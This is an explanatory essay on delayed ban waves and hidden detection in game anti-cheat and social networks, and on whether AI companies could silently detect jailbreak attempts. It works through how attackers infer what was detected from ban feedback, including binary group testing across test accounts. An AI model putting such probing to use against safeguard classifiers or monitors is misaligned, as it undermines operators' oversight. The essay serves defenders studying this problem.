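# Delayed ban waves in game anti-cheat, and whether silent detection would work against jailbreaks

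## Cheats, bans and jailbreaks: the background

Anti-cheat is the work of finding and banning people who use forbidden software in online games. Some game companies detect a cheat, show the player no sign of it, and deliberately wait days or weeks to ban the player together with others who used the same software, so that cheat developers cannot easily find out how it was detected. Companies that run AI models have a related problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its safeguards should withhold. The familiar response to a jailbreak attempt is to refuse immediately. Whether AI companies would gain from hiding what they detect, as game companies may, depends on what an attacker can observe and how much harm the attacker does while the company waits.

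### The market for cheats

Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, define cheating as any automated manipulation of the game program, its inputs or its on-screen image that gives a player an unfair advantage. Few cheaters write such software themselves. Every player runs the same game code, so one person can make a cheat that everyone else can use, as *GAN-Aimbots* (2022), a paper on machine-learned aiming cheats, points out. Cheat makers usually operate as businesses.

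In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites that sell cheats, most of them hosted in Europe and North America. The sites look like ordinary online shops, with customer reviews and payment by credit card. Subscriptions range from one-day trials to three months and cost roughly $10 to $240 a month. Some sites sell their own cheats, and others resell cheats from several makers. Most also have a status page that shows whether a cheat currently works and whether an anti-cheat system has detected it.

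Cheat sellers' accounts are not public, so the researchers estimated sales by multiplying each site's monthly visits by its average price and by the share of visitors who buy something at a normal online shop (0.7% to 4%). EngineOwning, the busiest site in their detailed sample, had about 510,000 visits a month and an average price of $13.80, which gives 3,600 to 20,400 customers and $49,000 to $281,000 in sales a month. Across all 80 sites, the method gives 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million in sales a year. The ranges are wide almost entirely because of the conversion rate, which comes from normal shops and may not fit a grey market. The only hard sales record the researchers found suggests that their estimates are too low. Court papers showed that a site called Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months, compared with the method's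 upper estimate of 3,699.

The law does little to stop cheating in games. Collins and colleagues name South Korea and China as the notable countries where it is a crime. Elsewhere, game companies have mostly sued for breach of copyright, with mixed results. The sites that the studio Bungie sued over *Destiny 2* were all still selling cheats when the researchers looked. Game companies therefore have to rely on their own defences.

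Players who buy cheats tend to come back after a ban. Riot Games, which runs the shooter *Valorant* and the team strategy game *League of Legends*, once let banned *League* players send in handwritten apologies. Phillip Koskinas of its anti-cheat team, writing under his screen name mirageofpenguins, reports that within six months Riot had again banned 91% of the accounts it forgave. Both games are free, so a banned player needs only a new account, which another group of traders sells. When he wrote, a *League* account already played up to level 30, the level required for ranked matches, cost about $1.99. The traders could charge so little because cheating software had leveled the accounts. If a ban removes only the account, the cheater can therefore replace it for about two dollars, with some inconvenience.

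Operators have responded by making bans harder to evade, though they disagree about how long a ban should last. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, makes bans from its own anti-cheat system permanent and non-negotiable. Since April 2025, *Fortnite* has banned players from matches for one year for a first cheating offence and for life for a second, according to Epic Games' *Where can I learn more about the changes to cheating offenses?*. Several operators also record serial numbers from a cheater's hardware, so that the cheater can't get around a ban by opening a new account on the same machine. Even so, in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, Koskinas concedes that no ban is truly permanent and that a determined cheater eventually gets back in.

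### What cheats do and how operators detect them

Two types of cheat dominate in shooting games. An aimbot points the weapon for the player. A wallhack, the most common form of what the trade calls ESP (extra-sensory perception), shows the player opponents hidden behind walls. It works because the game program on the player's computer already holds their positions in memory, so the cheat only has to read and draw them. Almost every product that Collins and colleagues saw on sale included both. Newer aimbots imitate human hand movements, since an instant snap onto an opponent's head is easy to spot. In *League of Legends*, the operator's server works out everything that happens and accepts only requests from the player's machine, which leaves less to tamper with. Cheaters there use scripting software, which reads the state of the match and presses the keys, dodging and attacking with timing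 no person could sustain. At best, players using it win about 80% of ranked games, according to mirageofpenguins' figures.

An anti-cheat program can detect a known cheat by searching the computer's memory for its signature, a series of bytes that the operator has taken from a copy of the cheat. This method produces few doubtful cases, but the operator must first get a copy, and a cheat maker who rewrites the matching part avoids detection until someone writes a new signature. For example, after an update to the shooter *Marvel Rivals* on 21 May 2026, its publisher, NetEase, noticed players using newly revised cheats, and by 25 May it had permanently banned 485 accounts. VGC's *Marvel Rivals executes ‘immediate, targeted purge’ after cheating spikes following weekend update* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had since added the signatures to its automatic penalties, and that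 anyone verified as using those cheats from then on would be banned immediately.

An operator can also check the player's computer for signs of tampering without knowing which cheat is in use. Anti-cheat programs compare the game's files with the originals, look for tools used to take software apart, and search for code that does not belong there. Cheats and anti-cheat programs often run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can access. *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers*, a secret club article by a security researcher with experience of game hacking, explains that a cheat that gets into the kernel before the game starts can hide from any anti-cheat program that runs with ordinary privileges. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes a common way to get into the kernel, by loading a legitimate driver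 with a known flaw and using the flaw to run unapproved code. Of the 11 shooters in the 2024 study, seven had anti-cheat software in the kernel, and one of those systems, Riot's Vanguard, loads when the computer starts. Cheaters can still evade these checks because they own the computer. Some now plug in a card that copies the game's memory to a second computer, which the anti-cheat program cannot inspect. Koskinas puts the price of a full set-up at more than $1,000.

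The remaining evidence is behaviour, which the operator can study on its own servers, out of the cheater's reach. Statistical models examine how players aim, move and react, and flag those who do not look human. Alangari and Alharbi cite a system that identified aimbots in the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* with 98.9% accuracy from mouse and keyboard data. Riot's best models, working only from the player input that reaches the server, find around 30–50% of cheats. mirageofpenguins calls wallhacks and similar cheats almost undetectable this way, because they change what the player knows without altering his input. The 98.9% figure measures accuracy on a prepared set of recordings, while Riot's measures detection in live play, where cheat makers adjust their products to avoid the model. Riot's figure is therefore the better guide to what an enforcement team can expect, though Riot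 has an interest in justifying software that many players resent having on their computers.

### From detection to ban

After detecting a cheat, the operator chooses how to respond. It can block the cheat or ban the account immediately, or it can use silent detection, which means recording that a player broke a rule without showing the player any sign of it. A ban that follows some time later is a delayed ban, and a ban wave is many delayed bans imposed together.

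Suppose a cheat maker releases a new build of his aimbot on 1 March. On 4 March the operator's staff buy a copy, find a signature and add it to the scanner. From then on, the operator's servers record each match in which somebody uses the build, but the cheater notices nothing and keeps playing. If the operator has kept the right data, it can also identify people who used the cheat before the staff discovered it. Riot, for instance, logs the location of every code library that loads into *League* and keeps the logs readily available for 14 days for this purpose. On 25 March the operator bans all 600 accounts on its list within an hour. A customer first recorded on 4 March has cheated for three more weeks and one who subscribed on 24 March for a day, but both lose their accounts at the same time. The cheat maker therefore gets much less feedback than he would have got from an instant ban.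 Feedback here means anything an attacker can observe that shows whether an attempt worked or was detected.

Riot does much the same, but only for some cheats. According to mirageofpenguins, Vanguard blocks as many cheating methods as it can. When a visible block would make the detection method too easy to work out, Vanguard detects the cheat passively and Riot acts later. Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT* lists a "delayed suspension" for accounts belonging to known re-offenders. Koskinas mentions a monthly ban wave against users of memory-reading cards in North America. He also reports a weekend in January, apparently in 2025, when *Valorant* bans ran at almost seven a minute, so the game has both ban waves and a steady stream of bans.

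A ban wave does not prove that an operator was hiding anything. *No Crying Foul* (Lilly, 2026) reported on 25 September that 2K Games had issued its first wave of permanent bans in the basketball game *NBA 2K27*, covering cheating since early access opened on 26 August. Some players were therefore banned a month after they cheated. But 2K had announced before launch that its enforcement would reach back to the first day and that better detection would arrive only after launch. It also says that it reviews every ban before applying it. Building the detector and checking its results could explain the whole delay. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the games industry, because the dates of bans are public but the reasons for them mostly are not.

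### How companies protect a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model runs on the company's own computers. The user sends it text through a website, an app or a programming interface and gets text back. He never holds a copy of the model, whereas a player has the game and usually part of the anti-cheat system on his own machine. (Models that anyone can download are another matter: once somebody runs one privately, no operator is there to detect anything or ban anyone.)

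The first protection is the model's own training. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and it learns to refuse similar ones. Because it learns a general tendency rather than a fixed list of forbidden words, it can also refuse requests that nobody wrote down in advance. It does this imperfectly, which leaves room for attack.

Companies can add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that flags harmful requests or answers. The classifier typically produces a score, and the company sets the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which here are honest users whom the system wrongly treats as attackers, such as a chemistry student or a nurse asking about overdoses. The company also decides what happens after a flag. The system can stop the answer, which shows the user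 that something has intervened, or it can let the answer through and record the flag, which is silent detection in the same sense as in a game.

Account enforcement works more slowly. Flags build up against an account, software or staff review them, and the company may warn, restrict or ban the user. Reviewing an account's whole history helps the company detect misuse that no single request reveals. As in games, how well a ban works depends on how easily the person can return. That depends in turn on whether a new account requires only an email address or also a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity.

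A jailbreak may defeat one of these protections and not the others. A prompt that overcomes the model's trained refusal can still set off the classifier, and an attacker who gets past both can still leave suspicious activity in the account's history. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests rather than on one question but not the next. Its finder can pass it on to people who can't find jailbreaks themselves, much as a cheat maker's customers don't need to know how to program.

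### Two attackers

Cheat makers can take apart the game and the anti-cheat program on their own computers, and they can test each version of a cheat on spare accounts before selling it. Koskinas argues that an instant block speeds up this testing, and that Riot therefore obscures and delays its response. A cheat that works for one match is of little use to its maker, who needs a product that keeps working for thousands of subscribers. Even if a ban wave comes three weeks after release, customers lose their accounts and the maker has to look for the fault.

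A jailbreak attacker cannot inspect the model or the classifier, so he tests prompts and learns from the responses. He knows from a refusal that an attempt failed. He may be a researcher, a hobbyist, or someone with a serious crime in mind. If he collects universal jailbreaks to sell or share, he needs them to keep working, just as a cheat maker needs his cheats to keep working. If he wants the answer to one dangerous question, he needs only one success, and he may have no further use for the account when it is banned three weeks later.

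## What an instant ban teaches a cheat maker

In 2024 Riot Games explained why it delays some *Valorant* bans, even though it can often detect cheaters as soon as they enter a game. If it banned them immediately, a cheat maker could run A/B tests, changing one part of the cheat at a time and checking whether Riot banned a new account that used it. He would soon learn how Riot had detected the cheat, rewrite the detected part and advertise the cheat as undetected again. Riot expects to catch him again eventually, but delaying bans slows each round of testing, so a detection method stays useful for longer.

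Koskinas put it more bluntly in a TechCrunch interview summarised by Slashdot: "To keep cheating dumb, we ban slower." Neither statement includes a figure for how long a detection keeps working with and without a delay, so the argument rests mostly on what a cheat maker could learn from a ban.

In 2023, Riot hid traps in the *League of Legends* program that worked only once, according to mirageofpenguins, because cheaters examined any resulting ban and quickly found the cause. Delaying bans doesn't keep cheaters from finding such a trap, but it can increase the number caught before they do. For example, if a cheat gained 40 users a day and its users found the trap one day after the first ban, instant bans would catch about 40 of them, while a ban wave after 14 days would catch 560.

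The argument matters most for cheat makers who are willing to test. Riot Games reported that the larger sellers of *League* scripts didn't try to evade its detections, while smaller private sellers promised undetected cheats for up to $300 a subscription. A seller who makes that promise has good reason to spend time and money finding out what Riot can detect.

### Sixteen components and one signature

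Delaying bans makes it harder for a cheat maker to work out which part of his cheat was detected. Suppose a cheat has 16 components, such as the code that loads its driver, the code that reads the game's memory and the code that moves the mouse. The operator has a signature for only one of them. When customers start losing their accounts, the cheat maker knows that something is wrong but not which component was detected.

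He makes a build with only eight of the components and runs it on a spare account. If the operator bans the account, the detected component is among those eight. If not, it is among the other eight. Each test halves the number of possible components, from 16 to 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so he needs four tests. With instant bans he could finish in an afternoon.

With a 14-day delay, he has to wait two weeks for each result before he can choose which components to test next, so four tests take 56 days. This is the slowdown Riot has in mind, but the tests take that long only if he runs them one at a time.

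He can instead run all four at once. He numbers the components from 0 to 15 and writes each number in binary, as four digits that are each 0 or 1. Component 11, for example, is 1011. The build on his first account contains every component whose first digit is 1, the build on his second account contains every component whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each build again has eight components. After 14 days the operator bans the first, third and fourth accounts and leaves the second alone. The pattern is 1011, so the operator must have detected component 11. (Component 0 is in none of the builds, so he would also run the complete cheat on a fifth account, to make sure that a wave without bans really points to component 0.)

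The delay holds this cheat maker up by 14 days, but he still finds the component he needs to rewrite. If rewriting one component takes two days, instant bans let him finish the repair in about two days, including an afternoon to find the right component. With delayed bans, he needs 16 days if he tests on four accounts at once, or 58 days if he tests one build after another. He could also skip the search and rewrite all 16 components in 32 days, so a longer delay could never extend the repair beyond that.

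The cheat maker also starts looking for a fault later, because he had no reason to look during the 14 days before the first customers lost their accounts. The signature stays useful for about 30 days after the operator first detected the cheat, instead of two.

### Unreliable bans

To hide information as well as delay it, the operator has to make bans less reliable evidence of what it can detect. mirageofpenguins writes that Riot obscures its methods through "seemingly arbitrary bans". Suppose the operator bans each detected account in a wave with probability 0.7 and leaves the rest for a later wave. When a test account survives, the cheat maker no longer knows whether the build went undetected or the account was detected but not yet banned.

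With four accounts, he now gets the wrong answer about half the time. Each binary digit of the detected component's number is equally likely to be 0 or 1. He always reads a 0 correctly because the account survives, but he reads a 1 correctly only if the operator bans the account, which happens 70% of the time. He therefore reads each digit correctly 85% of the time on average, and all four correctly 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the time. When he gets the wrong answer, he spends two days rewriting a harmless component and his customers lose their accounts again.

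He can solve most of this problem by running each build on four accounts. The chance that all four copies of a detected build escape the wave is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, and the chance that he identifies the right component rises to 98%. He needs 16 accounts instead of four, which cost $31.84 at the $1.99 each that mirageofpenguins quoted for *League* accounts ready for ranked play. Alternatively, he can keep his four accounts running through four waves and reach the same 0.8% in 56 days.

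| How the cheat maker tests | Accounts | Cost at $1.99 each | Time | Chance of finding the right component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant bans, one build after another | up to 4 | up to $7.96 | an afternoon | 100% |
| 14-day delay, one build after another | up to 4 | up to $7.96 | 56 days | 100% |
| 14-day delay, four builds at once | 4 | $7.96 | 14 days | 100% |
| The same, with bans 70% likely | 4 | $7.96 | 14 days | 52% |
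| The same, with four accounts per build | 16 | $31.84 | 14 days | 98% |

This unreliability hurts other players more than it hurts the cheat maker. If the operator has detected 600 customers of the cheat, about 180 keep playing after the first wave and 54 after the second, while the cheat maker spends an extra $23.88. Leaving each account's ban to chance is therefore a poor tradeoff for the operator.

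The 0.8% figure assumes that the operator decides independently whether to ban each account. If it instead makes one decision for each build, all four copies survive together with probability 0.3, and the cheat maker learns nothing from the extra accounts. The operator could also withhold bans only from accounts that look like tests, such as new accounts that play one match with an incomplete cheat, and still ban all 600 customers on time.

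A second signature also makes the test harder to interpret, without leaving extra cheaters in the game. Suppose the operator can detect components 3 (0011) and 5 (0101). With reliable bans, the cheat maker loses the last three of his four accounts. He reads the result, 0111, as component 7 and rewrites that component, which the operator never detected. He can avoid this mistake by putting each component alone on its own account, which reveals any number of signatures in one wave. That takes 16 accounts, or 64 if he wants four copies of each because bans are unreliable. Even 64 accounts cost $127.36, less than half of one $300 subscription.

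This kind of test would miss some detections. If the operator looks at how a player aims, or at two components working together, a build with a single component may never trigger the detection. The cheat maker would then see 16 clean results, but the full cheat would still get his customers banned.

### The real cost of a test account

Before Riot brought Vanguard to *League*, an account cost $1.99, so money hardly limited how much a cheat maker could test. mirageofpenguins reports in */dev* that Riot later banned 3.5 million bot accounts before traders had sold them, aiming to dry up the market. It is unclear how far the price then rose. But a cheat maker who doesn't need ranked matches for a test can open a new account for free.

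The computer is harder to replace than the account. On Windows 11, Vanguard requires a security chip called a TPM, which mirageofpenguins describes as hardware identification that is very hard to swap or fake. Riot also suspends accounts that it links to earlier offenders, so if a cheat maker runs 16 test accounts on one computer, a single detection could lead to bans on accounts whose builds were clean. He would then learn little about which of his components were detected. To get a reliable result, he needs a separate machine for each account, or a way to make one machine pass for many. If each convincing hardware identity cost $50 (an invented figure), identities for 64 accounts would cost him $3,200.

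He also has to hope that the operator treats his test accounts like his customers' accounts. With Vanguard, Riot can send different checks to players it considers riskier. A build might pass on an established account with no suspicious history but fail on the account of a customer Riot already suspects.

An operator with people undercover in cheat-making communities may be able to learn which component a cheat maker blames for a ban. Slashdot reports that Riot has had people in such communities for years, and that they have given away information about its anti-cheat system to gain trust. If the cheat maker blames the wrong component, the operator has less reason to delay the next wave.

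In *League*, most of Riot's deliberate delays appear to be much shorter than 14 days. Riot's main measure of enforcement is time to action, the number of games a cheater plays before a ban. In *League* this fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10 after Vanguard arrived, and mirageofpenguins calls the remaining delay mostly deliberate. At roughly half an hour a game, a test would take less than five hours of play on average. Riot chooses the delay according to the cheat and the cheater, so an average this low could still include some much longer delays.

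mirageofpenguins also explains why Riot does not simply push the number to zero. The company separately tracks time to detection, which is how long a new cheat, or a new version of one, exists before Riot can detect it. Faster bans cause cheat makers to update sooner, and each update gives Riot something new to find. An operator who looks only at time to action could therefore be banning known cheats very quickly while new versions go undetected for longer.

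### Learning from late and mixed results

A cheat maker with many customers can also learn from their complaints without using up test accounts, but the complaints are hard to interpret. He may hear that 30 customers lost their accounts this week without knowing which version of the cheat each was using when the operator detected it.

Mathematicians study a related problem under the name of the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player has K arms to choose from and pulls one in each of T rounds. Every arm pays a random reward between 0 and 1, and its average reward is fixed but unknown to the player. He wants to find the best arm without wasting too many pulls on the others. His regret is the total expected reward he gives up by not pulling the best arm every time:

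Regret = Tμ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards of the arms he pulled in rounds 1, 2 and so on. For a cheat maker, an arm could be one version of his cheat, and a reward could be a customer who keeps his account.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a player who pulls slot-machine arms and gets the rewards late. After each round he sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in it, not which pulls produced them. Their method is to pull the same arm many times in a row. If the run is much longer than the average delay, most of the rewards that arrive during it come from that arm. The player then drops the arms that do clearly worse than the best one and repeats the comparison with longer runs.

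If the player knows the average delay, written E[τ], and knows a limit on the delay that is not too large, his expected regret grows no faster than a constant multiple of

√(KT log K) + K × E[τ]

For comparison, a standard method with immediate feedback has a bound of √(KT log T). The delay adds the term K × E[τ], which doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If the player knows the average delay but no limit on it, the added term grows slowly with the number of rounds, by a factor of log T. Mixing the rewards together adds almost nothing to the bound. Pike-Burke and colleagues ran simulations over 250,000 rounds with two arms that gave rewards 50% and 60% of the time. Their method's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret of a method that could match each reward to the pull that produced it.

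Over a long enough period, a learner can cope with feedback that is both late and mixed, but a cheat maker has much less time. Suppose he has 16 versions, tries one a day and faces an average delay of 14 days. With the unknown constant set to 1, the delay term in the bound is 16 × 14 = 224. After 60 days the other term is about 52, for a total of 276. The most he could lose in 60 rounds is 60, so the bound guarantees him nothing. It falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 350 days, and by then the operator has probably changed what it detects.

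The operator can also break the assumptions behind the result. Each arm's average must stay fixed, but a new signature can make a safe version unsafe overnight, and earlier test results then mislead the cheat maker. The delays must be independent, but in a ban wave everybody's ban arrives on the same day. The cheat maker must also know the average delay, or at least an upper limit on it, and the operator can change its schedule without telling anyone.

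Pike-Burke and colleagues cite a finding by Joulani and colleagues that fits this situation better. Delay adds to the player's regret when rewards follow fixed distributions, but multiplies it when an opponent can choose the rewards. An operator who keeps adding and changing signatures should gain more from a delay than one who keeps the same signatures and bans late.

### Hidden responses at Facebook and Instagram

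Social networks have the same problem with spammers and phishers, who steal passwords by imitating trusted people or sites. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the system Facebook used against them, which then checked 25 billion user actions a day. The paper divides the contest into four repeating phases. In Attack, Facebook has not yet noticed the attack. In Detect, it has noticed and is preparing a response. In Defense, the response is working and the attacker has not realised it. In Mutate, the attacker has realised and is changing method. Facebook tries to shorten Attack and Detect, when the attacker is in control, and to lengthen Defense and Mutate.

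Facebook lengthens Defense by hiding its response. Messages sent from a suspected phishing account stay visible to that account but are hidden from everyone else, including the intended victim. The attacker may check one of his own accounts and conclude that everything is working. Stein and colleagues call this "subverting attack canaries". A canary is something an attacker watches to learn whether the defender has caught him.

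To lengthen Mutate, Facebook looks for features of an attack that are hard to change. Phishers once sent messages with predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter, so they added punctuation, images and formatting code. Facebook then started using their network addresses, among other signals, and the phishers had to switch to networks of hijacked computers. A game operator can do the same with the 16 components. If it writes its signature for a component that takes 20 days to rewrite, rather than one that takes two, the cheat maker needs at least 20 days to repair his cheat, even if he learns from an instant ban exactly what to fix.

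Facebook's hidden response immediately stops phishing messages from reaching people, whereas a cheater awaiting a delayed ban keeps ruining matches. In Stein and colleagues' terms, an operator who has detected a cheat but not acted is still in the Detect phase, which they want to keep as short as possible. They prefer a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of users today, when an attack affects 1,000 people, to one that wrongly flags 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They also argue that removing a fake account early makes it less valuable to the attacker, who gets less use out of it. Their paper supports hiding a response but gives little support for delaying one.

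It also contains no experiment on whether hiding worked. An outside test from the same period found weaknesses in the system as a whole. Researchers ran a network of automated fake accounts on Facebook for about eight weeks, according to their abstract in *Full Program*, the schedule of the ACSAC computer security conference. Up to 80% of their attempts to connect with real users succeeded, and they judged Facebook's defences not effective enough. Better hiding would not have helped much against accounts that Facebook had failed to detect.

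*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment on Instagram that compared a visible response with a hidden one. It studied services that sell likes and followers. Customers give a service their Instagram passwords, and it uses their accounts to follow people and like photos automatically. The researchers set a daily limit based on normal activity and acted only on what went above it. For one group of accounts, Instagram blocked the excess immediately. For another, it let follows go through and removed them a day later. A control group faced neither measure.

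In a six-week test in 2017, the services reacted to the block on follows almost immediately. They reduced their activity to just below the limit and then kept testing where the limit was, much as the cheat maker searches for the component that was detected. They did not react to the delayed removals. Each measure had covered only a tenth of accounts, so DeKoven and colleagues repeated the test on 90% of them, with a week of delayed removal followed by a week of blocking. The services again carried on as normal during the first week, and Boostgram, the researchers' example service, cut back once the blocking began.

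For several more months, Instagram kept removing follows after a delay and blocking likes. The services moved their likes to other networks, where the block did not apply, and one used a large set of proxies to hide where its traffic came from. One service later moved its follows back into the network where Instagram was still quietly removing them. But the visible block on likes did hurt one service, Hublaagram, which could no longer deliver enough likes and eventually stopped taking payments.

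This is much better evidence than Riot's account of its own reasoning, because accounts in the same period received different treatment and the researchers could watch how the services responded. But the hidden measure was harder to notice than a delayed ban. It removed the unwanted follows within a day and left the customer's account in place, so little drew the seller's attention. A banned player finds out as soon as he tries to log in, and he can tell whoever sold him the cheat.

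## Choosing what to hide and how long to wait

An operator cannot hide a detection forever, because banned customers complain. But it can choose which detections to hide, how to hide them, and how long to wait before banning anyone. Riot and Valve have chosen differently, and Valve has changed its approach at least twice.

### Block, ban or record

According to mirageofpenguins, Riot's rule is to block a cheat openly unless doing so would reveal too much about what Vanguard looks for. Riot therefore has to judge what each cheat's maker could do with that knowledge.

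A cheat maker can often do little with what he learns from a block. mirageofpenguins openly lists the kinds of driver that Vanguard blocks to keep cheats out of the kernel: drivers with a known flaw that lets other code in, older drivers whose signatures lack a timestamp (cheaters have stolen many of the certificates behind them), and drivers that cheat makers have signed while posing as ordinary software companies. If a cheat maker has collected 30 flawed drivers and Riot blocks 27 of them, he can see immediately which ones fail to load and find the other three in an afternoon. If Riot silently recorded the 27 instead, he could not tell them from the three until his customers lost their accounts, but all 30 would work in the meantime. Blocking gives him some information but leaves him with only three working drivers, and once Riot blocks those too, he has to find a flaw that nobody has listed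 yet.

Riot is equally open about some hardware checks. ItsGamerDoc, a member of its anti-cheat team, describes a flaw in motherboards from Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and Asrock. The boards reported that a protection against memory-reading cards was on, although it had not started properly in the first seconds after power-up. A cheater could use those seconds to insert code and hide it. The manufacturers released firmware updates, and Riot now stops *Valorant* from starting on some players' computers until they install the update or switch on the missing protection. Riot shows these players instructions, from which a cheater learns only that he must close the gap his cheat depends on.

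Blocking also worked well against bots, by Riot's own count. When Vanguard came to *League*, Riot's servers stopped accepting connections from machines that did not run it, and the time bots spent in the game fell from more than a million hours a day to fewer than 5,000. Bot operators knew exactly what had stopped them, and some tried to get around it with virtual machines running old versions of macOS, where Riot did not yet require Vanguard. Judging by these figures, very few had come back.

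An open block also affects honest players. Soon after its launch in 2020, Vanguard blocked a driver for keyboard lighting because cheaters were using it to load their own code. The keyboards' owners had to wait until the developers released a new driver.

When Riot cannot block a cheat, it has to choose between an immediate ban and a delayed one. mirageofpenguins writes that the delay depends on how sophisticated the cheat is and how visible the cheater is, but does not say whether each factor lengthens or shortens it. This probably means that Riot waits longest when the cheat is sophisticated and the player is discreet.

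Suppose an operator can detect two cheats. One is a public script with 5,000 users, whose seller makes no attempt to evade detection. The other is a private cheat with 50 users, whose seller will start rewriting it after the first ban. Each user plays five matches a day. If the operator waits 14 days, users of the public script play another 350,000 matches in total, and the operator gains nothing, because the script's signature would have kept working after an immediate ban. Users of the private cheat play another 3,500 matches, and its signature may stay useful for weeks longer. The operator should ban the public script's users immediately and consider waiting to ban the private cheat's users.

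Visibility matters for a different reason. If a player spins in circles and hits every shot, his opponents report him. The maker of his cheat then can't tell whether the anti-cheat software or the reports led to the ban, so an immediate ban reveals little. A careful wallhack user gives his opponents much less to report, so if the operator bans him after one match, the software is the obvious explanation.

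### Valve's changes of course

Valve introduced Valve Anti-Cheat, or VAC, with *Counter-Strike* in 2002. Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a wiki article that users can edit, says the first bans lasted 24 hours and that Valve later lengthened them to one year and then five. The esports site Blix.gg says the early bans followed detection almost immediately, but this is less certain because it also says they lasted two years, which does not match the wiki. A post in Slashdot's *Valve Gets Tough On Counter-Strike Cheaters* describes much more aggressive banning from April 2004, after Valve silently sent a rapid series of VAC updates to *Counter-Strike* servers.

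Valve apparently introduced the deliberate delay with the second version of VAC, in 2005. From then on, according to the wiki, VAC flagged an account as soon as it found a cheat, but the player noticed nothing until Valve banned them permanently, usually a few days to a week later. Valve's documentation supports the main points, but not the date. According to *Goals and methodology*, Valve's page for game developers, VAC is partly meant to make it hard for cheaters to know whether Valve is currently detecting a cheat, so it marks the account for a ban that takes effect a few days later. Blix.gg puts the usual wait at three to four weeks. Valve's figure deserves more weight, although Valve also used to tell banned players that the wait could last weeks.

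eTeknix's *Valve Report Issuing 95,000 Bans In Just 7 Days* attributes a second purpose to Valve's waves. If a cheat seems safe, more people use it, and a later wave catches more of them. The two purposes call for different timing. To hide what it detects, Valve should wait for an irregular length of time, so that the date of a ban reveals nothing about the date of detection. To catch as many users as possible, it should wait until few new customers are joining, even if that makes the waves easier to predict.

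It is hard to tell whether Valve still waits a few days. Its current support page on VAC doesn't mention a delay. Its page for developers, *Anti-cheat and Game Bans*, had a section on VAC in April 2024, but by March 2026 it covered only bans that developers impose themselves.

Valve has clearly added a system that acts during the match. PC Gamer's *It looks like Counter-Strike 2 will cancel matches immediately* reported that in March 2023 a Twitter user found a message in the test version of *Counter-Strike 2* for matches cancelled by something called VAC Live. In the patch notes of 6 June, quoted in Dot Esports' *CS2’s VAC Live system is already banning cheaters faster than ever*, Valve announced that VAC would now ban cheaters live. The match now ends after the current round, except when the cheater has just lost the final round, and nobody's rank changes.

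Other games have moved the same way. TechPowerUp reports that in 2024 Valve's *Deadlock* began letting the other players vote on whether a detected cheater would be banned immediately, which ended the match, or turned into a frog and banned afterwards. Rocket League (2026) announced on 28 April that Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat would cancel a match in progress when it found a violation.

With VAC Live, a cheat maker may learn by the end of a round whether Valve detects his cheat. Since May 2026 he may also learn which of Valve's systems caught him. Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* reported that *Counter-Strike 2* had begun to name VACnet, Valve's machine-learning system, as the source of some bans, and to show who had received them. Valve seems to run ban waves alongside these immediate bans. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) describes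 a wave that followed an update in January, with many of the banned players protesting their innocence.

VACnet may explain why Valve can accept the extra feedback. Secrecy did help at first. John McDonald of Valve said in 2018 that VACnet caught many cheaters while they did not know it was running, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. But VACnet judges how a person plays, and a cheat maker can do less with a ban based on behaviour than with one based on a signature. He can respond to a signature ban by rewriting the matching bytes, which leaves the cheat just as strong, but to get around a behavioural ban he has to make the cheat aim less well. Sellers of Instagram followers did much the same when they cut their activity to just below the visible limit, which still left Instagram with less abuse than before. This explanation is an inference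 from how the two kinds of detection work, and Valve may have had other reasons, such as players' anger at finishing a match with a known cheater.

### Keeping the method secret

The easiest precaution is to ban people without explaining how the operator caught them. Valve keeps detailed records of every VAC ban but won't tell a player which program caused his, because the answer would help only cheat developers, according to Valve's *I've been VAC banned*. A message naming the detected component would spare the cheat maker with 16 components all four tests and the 14-day wait for their results. Withholding this information also makes it harder for a wrongly banned player to defend himself. Valve advises the developers of other games to explain clearly, inside the game, why a banned player can't play. They can do this by telling him he is banned for cheating, without naming the cheat.

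Operators can also move decisions from the player's computer to their own servers. McGraw, who co-wrote a book on cheating in online games, describes how *World of Warcraft* players could teleport by changing their character's position in their own computer's memory. The designers had trusted a part of the game that the cheater controlled. Cheaters can also study whatever runs on their machines. Packman, Riot's earlier anti-cheat system for *League*, hid its detections inside the game program, and mirageofpenguins admits that getting past them had become almost a training exercise. Vanguard mostly sends short results to Riot's servers, such as whether a certain series of bytes is present in memory, and Riot decides there how to respond. A cheat maker may notice that Vanguard records the location of every code library that *League* loads, but he can't see which of those libraries lead to a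 ban.

A cheat developer may still learn something from the checks themselves, because to search a computer for a series of bytes, the operator has to send it that series or something derived from it. So it helps not to send every check to everyone. John Cook, then the lead engineer of Steam, said in 2010 that Valve constantly updated VAC and sent it out in small portions, so that hackers only ever saw a small part of it running. According to mirageofpenguins, Vanguard's driver contains only fixed code and stores no settings between sessions. Riot switches the driver's features on remotely during play, so it can change what Vanguard does without sending out a new driver.

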